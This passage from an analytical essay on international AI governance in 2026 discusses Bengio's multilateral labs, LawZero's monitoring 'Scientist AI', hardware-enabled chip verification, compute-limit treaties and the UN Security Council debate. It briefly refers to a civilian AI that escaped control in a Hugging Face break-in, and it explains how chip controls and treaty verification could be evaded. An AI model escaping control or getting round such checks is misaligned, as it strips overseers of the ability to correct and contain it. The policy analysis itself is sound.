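| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures are extrapolated from past growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. They leave out salaries, and a leading company may pay for several runs a year. They are also very uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times their own estimate.

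The partnership would have some assets. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who left home for American companies, so the partnership would still have to attract some of them. Most of the chips would come from American suppliers, so the US government could still cut off the supply.

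If the partnership succeeded, it would add a competitor to the race. Abecassis and colleagues want it to reach the frontier and perhaps "even surpass" it. They promise members stronger economies and military capabilities, whereas the 2023 article warned that such national interests could start an arms race and push safety aside. A rival may mistake the pursuit of military strength for a pursuit of dominance. The partnership would also have fewer main sites than members, and streamlined governance to avoid slow consensus. Both choices would make it more competitive but weaken the checks that the original network was meant to provide.

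Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could be useful without leading the race. Countries with their own frontier model would have more influence over international rules, and a project known for responsible development could draw researchers away from less careful companies. The first point is convincing, since the United States and China have little reason to consult countries that have nothing to withhold. But the members would have this influence only if they were willing to give up their model in exchange for a slowdown, and many would be reluctant to do so after spending tens of billions of dollars on sovereignty.

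### LawZero

LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in June 2025, is the closest thing to one of the laboratories he proposes. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system to monitor and restrain AI agents. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed CAN$300 million to it, or US$216 million according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) described the sum as "up to" CAN$300 million. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

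On the blueprint's estimates, the full amount would cover 45% of one leading training run in 2025, 19% of one in 2026 and about 3% of one in 2028, or 1% of a leading cluster in 2028. This budget is therefore enough for LawZero to do the safety research that the Aspen essay recommends, but not to train competitive frontier models. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers that Transformer published in October, Bengio wrote that LawZero had a plan "to secure billions more" and was running its own race, to avoid a catastrophic loss of control.

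LawZero says its non-profit status protects it from market and government pressure, but it still depends on governments with interests of their own. Riehl quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, as saying the investment would help build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) mentions the investment together with support for Cohere, a commercial AI developer. In July LawZero (2026) also accepted computing resources from Nvidia, which earns its money from the AI boom. None of this is evidence of interference, and relying on two governments is better than relying on one. But in his 2023 article, Bengio wanted a group of democracies to negotiate the funding jointly and rule out such national aims.

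### Oversight in late 2026

The US government still has little control over frontier AI compared with what the Aspen essay asks for. Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model in 2026. That may well have been the right decision, but it did not bind any competitor, and Anthropic could have decided differently. Transformer made a similar complaint about OpenAI in a September headline, which said that scrapping a model called Astra 6.1 looked like "a good call" but that OpenAI should not be the one to make it.

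That month President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", AFP reported. Two weeks later, on 29 September, his administration and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes deadlines for the companies to hire outside auditors.

The accord should make the companies somewhat more visible, but a voluntary commitment gives the government no power to stop a dangerous training run, which is the control Bengio wanted. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, discuss an earlier pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. They object that evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival. Auditors under the accord would have the same problem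 if they worked on similar terms. In his October letter, Bengio doubted that enough regulation would arrive in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

### A citizens' assembly

In Bengio's designs, "democratic" mostly describes the governments that share control. Citizens have a say only through the leaders they elect. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants people to take part directly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes a three-stage process. AI systems with hundreds of millions of users would first ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft of shared principles within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. Finally, national citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question and make recommendations, would feed into a global assembly that could amend or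 replace the draft. She suggests that the UN convene the global assembly.

Parts of this have worked on a small scale. In 2022 Meta organised online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. Landemore admits that AI users may not represent humanity, and that models could distort their answers when summarising them. She cites a comparison by The Economist in which the values of 25 frontier models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. The later stages are meant to correct such errors, but they would take years.

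The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but their critics can cite. She and Tang also give the assembly a role in a slowdown, as a witness that rival governments could believe because it belonged to neither the companies nor any state. This would be hard to achieve with participants from China, who might not feel free to contradict their government.

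A citizens' assembly could give the public a say over the purpose and limits of Bengio's laboratories, which his design leaves governments to decide. It could not replace the laboratories, because it could not secure model weights or shut down a rogue AI. Its members would also need to know what the most advanced systems could do in order to judge whether a slowdown was real, and the laboratories would keep much of that secret.

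## An AGI treaty and how compliance could be checked

Multilateral laboratories would restrain only the countries that took part in them, so Bengio also wants a treaty on AGI to restrain the rest. His fourth intervention is to develop verification, the procedures and technology that let each party to a treaty check that the others comply. He argues that without it states would refuse to sign, or would sign and keep racing. No reliable method existed in 2024, and he expected one to take time to develop, so the work has to start well before governments agree on a treaty's terms.

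### The nuclear precedent

Bengio says that verification made nuclear treaties possible, and history mostly supports him. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two could not agree on inspections. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which did not show in the photographs. States do sometimes sign treaties they cannot check, but they then have less reason to keep them. That same year, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme.

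Nuclear inspectors mainly track quantities of nuclear material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and compares what it measures at a country's sites with the country's own records. Plutonium comes from large specialised plants, and a country that gives some away has less left. A trained AI model is a file, so a developer can give away a copy and still have the original. It is also not easy to tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

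In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio admits that software is "easy to modify and hide", so he suggests monitoring chips instead. Training frontier AI takes thousands of chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Aspen essay therefore proposes hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI chips that report on or limit how their owners use them.

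### A scheme built into the chips

The essay cites a design from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). David Dalrymple, who co-wrote that paper, also gave Bengio feedback on the essay. The group revised the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for a British government research agency.

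A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. It could count the AI chip's operations and sign the total with a secret key, which proves that the total came from that device. The processors on thousands of chips could then combine their totals into one statement, for example that training a model took fewer operations than an agreed limit. A rival government would learn that the developer had complied, without learning the exact number or how the model works.

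The processor could also enforce rules by blocking a large training run unless the owner had a current licence, requiring safety tests during training, or encrypting a finished model so that it ran only on approved chips. In the 2025 version, enforcement is optional. Petrie and colleagues point out that a system used only for verification would give states no new power to coerce anyone.

Changing the rules would require signatures from a quorum of authorised parties. If the quorum were five out of seven states, no state could impose a rule alone, and any three could block one. Under another suggestion in the design, chips would stop working unless they received an update every few months, so those three states could halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign. In the 2024 version, however, owners could always return to a permanently approved minimum rule, such as a limit on how many chips may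 work together. Small users could then keep using their chips, but frontier training would be prevented.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erases the secret key, so the device could no longer sign valid reports. The mechanism could also permanently disable the chip. In the 2025 version, nobody can trigger it remotely because it is separate from the guarantee processor. This matters to governments that worry about an enemy switching off their data centres during a war.

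Much of this does not exist yet. In 2024 a team was building a prototype from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. The 2025 reports still call for an open-source guarantee processor, enclosures that can withstand a determined state, and protocols for checking claims about training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys the engineering choices, including firmware changes and additions to existing chips, which would be quicker than designing new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that those a treaty most needs, including on-chip metering and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still at the research stage.

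China would also have to trust that the guarantee processor, a device inside American-designed chips, contained nothing hidden, so its design would be open to inspection down to the source code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the need for this trust by recording traffic where a whole cluster of chips connects to the outside world.

Simpler checks could come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that a treaty could later adopt. One method is to time how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This helps against smuggling but doesn't show what the chip is computing.

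### How long a compute limit would last

The simplest treaty rule would limit the number of operations in a training run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶, and that a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at that limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for about 96 days. A site with that many chips needs its own substation and a lot of cooling, so it is hard to hide.

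But with better algorithms, a much smaller site would soon be enough. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. The table shows how many chips would be needed to match the original model in the same 96 days.

| Years later | Sixfold gain a year | Threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
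| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 830 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 140 | 1,100 |

A fixed limit would still catch anyone using the new methods at full scale, but it would not stop a smaller developer from reaching a level of ability that had seemed dangerous two years earlier. Inspectors could lower the limit by a factor of six each year, but they would have to watch many more buildings.

This has already begun to happen. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with that limit would not have covered them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, so outsiders would have overestimated how much the limit covered.

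Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use it to run experiments and automated researchers, as well as for the final training run. Limits on a company's total stock of chips may therefore remain effective longer than limits on single training runs, though they would also restrict harmless uses.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Bengio's treaty would allow laboratories to develop AGI under shared supervision. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that would instead stop progress towards ASI, potentially for decades. The institute, a Californian non-profit, believes ASI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

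Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size of the example above. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the chip limit leaves a wide margin at first.

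Efficiency gains would use up that margin. At a sixfold gain each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a 10²⁶ run today after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods. They think inspectors could enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That number is less reassuring now that AI agents do much of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that monitoring declared chips can stop developers from using forbidden methods on them, but cannot rule out discoveries on small secret clusters.

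Checks under the draft could begin without new chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to data centres, while intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips. This weakens Bengio's claim that verification technology must come first, because two governments that were frightened enough could start with inspectors, cameras and power records. The missing technology would let them check each other without revealing their secrets, but Petrie and colleagues concede that states with enough mutual trust might not need it.

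Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting a project. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, except that it would follow a published rule. An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A small council could respond quickly to technical change, but it would give two governments authority over everyone else's AI. Bengio wanted power spread more widely, though neither government would be allowed to build the ASI that he most fears someone will abuse.

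Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would work technically if states adopted it at once. They warned that if a developer had already trained an AI able to automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained, which would be more invasive. AI now does much of that research, so the draft treaty may already need those controls.

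### Why arms control may not fit

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the fullest argument, placing AI in a "dead zone" where military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who examined a frontier model might learn about its owner's weapons, industry and trade secrets all at once, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

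This is a strong objection to a treaty on military AI. It is weaker against a limit on training, because a training run's operations can be counted the same way whether the customer is an army or a bank. The secrecy problem remains, but the guarantee processor would address it, if anyone can build it. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would use distinct hardware or watermarks to make military systems recognisable. That could calm an arms race but would do little about a civilian AI that escaped control, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Their analysis also assumes that the major powers will reach AI milestones at nearly the same time, whereas Bengio worries about one of them pulling far ahead.

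Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because each side may misjudge how far the other has got. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. But the benefit comes largely from the transparency, which verification could provide without speeding up the race.

A more general worry is that a government will cheat. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which an agreement holds if a government that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. If compliance counts as 1 and both losing and catastrophe count as zero, cheating is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, so the two choices are nearly equal at these values. A government that thought winning was twice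 as good as keeping the agreement would cheat unless detection cut its chance of winning below 56%. Inspectors therefore have to discover a violation early enough for the other governments to respond.

Slow negotiation makes this worse. If talks took three years and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the limit first proposed would be 216 times too generous by the time the treaty was signed. A treaty would need a quick way to revise its limits, such as the quorum in the chip design or the council in the draft agreement.

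Bengio replied to such doubts in July 2024. He accepted that treaties are hard and recommended studying the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. He thought success depended on a shared interest, in this case avoiding extinction, and on the ability to check compliance. Governments would need to understand the risks better, and poorer countries would need a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would use AI to dominate them. He also wanted strong security for model weights, because chip controls would not stop a thief from running or adapting a stolen model.

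Bengio conceded that chip controls could fail if someone found a way to cut the cost of training "by many orders of magnitude", which he called possible but far from certain. This understates the problem by suggesting that such a cut would take a sudden discovery. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, ordinary progress cuts the cost by two orders of magnitude in under three years. Bengio's more general answer, that several imperfect safeguards are better than one, is more convincing. Chip controls might give governments a few years to develop other safeguards, but they could not support a permanent treaty alone.

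### Bengio at the Security Council

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 as its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called for a collective agreement that "no company and no country" should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance.

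In the speech, Bengio does not mention his multilateral laboratories, and he asks whether AGI should be built at all rather than who should build it. His main test is whether anyone can show that the system is safe, so even a democratic, well-governed laboratory would have to stop if it could not show this. This brings him closer to the draft agreement, but he sets no compute limit or minimum delay, and development could go ahead once the evidence was good enough.

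The new test is better suited to accidents than to abuses of power. A perfectly obedient ASI might satisfy the experts and still help a president carry out a self-coup. Bengio named concentration of power as one of three global threats, but his remedy, "real global dialogue", is much vaguer than licensing. Insurance would make companies pay for moderate risks in advance, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that also destroyed the insurer.

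Safety is also harder to verify than the size of a training run. To call a system safe to train, experts would have to judge it before it existed. A foreign government would then have to trust their judgement, or repeat the tests without seeing the model. Petrie and colleagues think chips could eventually support such private tests, but they consider making tests that a developer could not manipulate a very difficult open problem.

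### How governments responded

The United States rejected international control of AI. The day before the meeting, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed "globalist" control and that America would keep racing to lead, as Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The administration preferred voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord six days later.

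China was more welcoming. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), it does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* for the state news agency Xinhua. China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses to negotiate. It also has a veto in the Security Council, and its support for oversight in principle does not mean it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

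Other governments were also divided. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted common rules and a global mechanism under the UN, while Russia said each state should decide its own controls. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what frontier models can do.

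The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation counts among the main developments of the week. Bengio had asked the Council for a similar but broader arrangement, with a common definition of incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Incident reports are easier to agree on than limits because they need no inspectors in data centres and expose relatively few secrets, but rivals learn of a failure from them only after it has happened.
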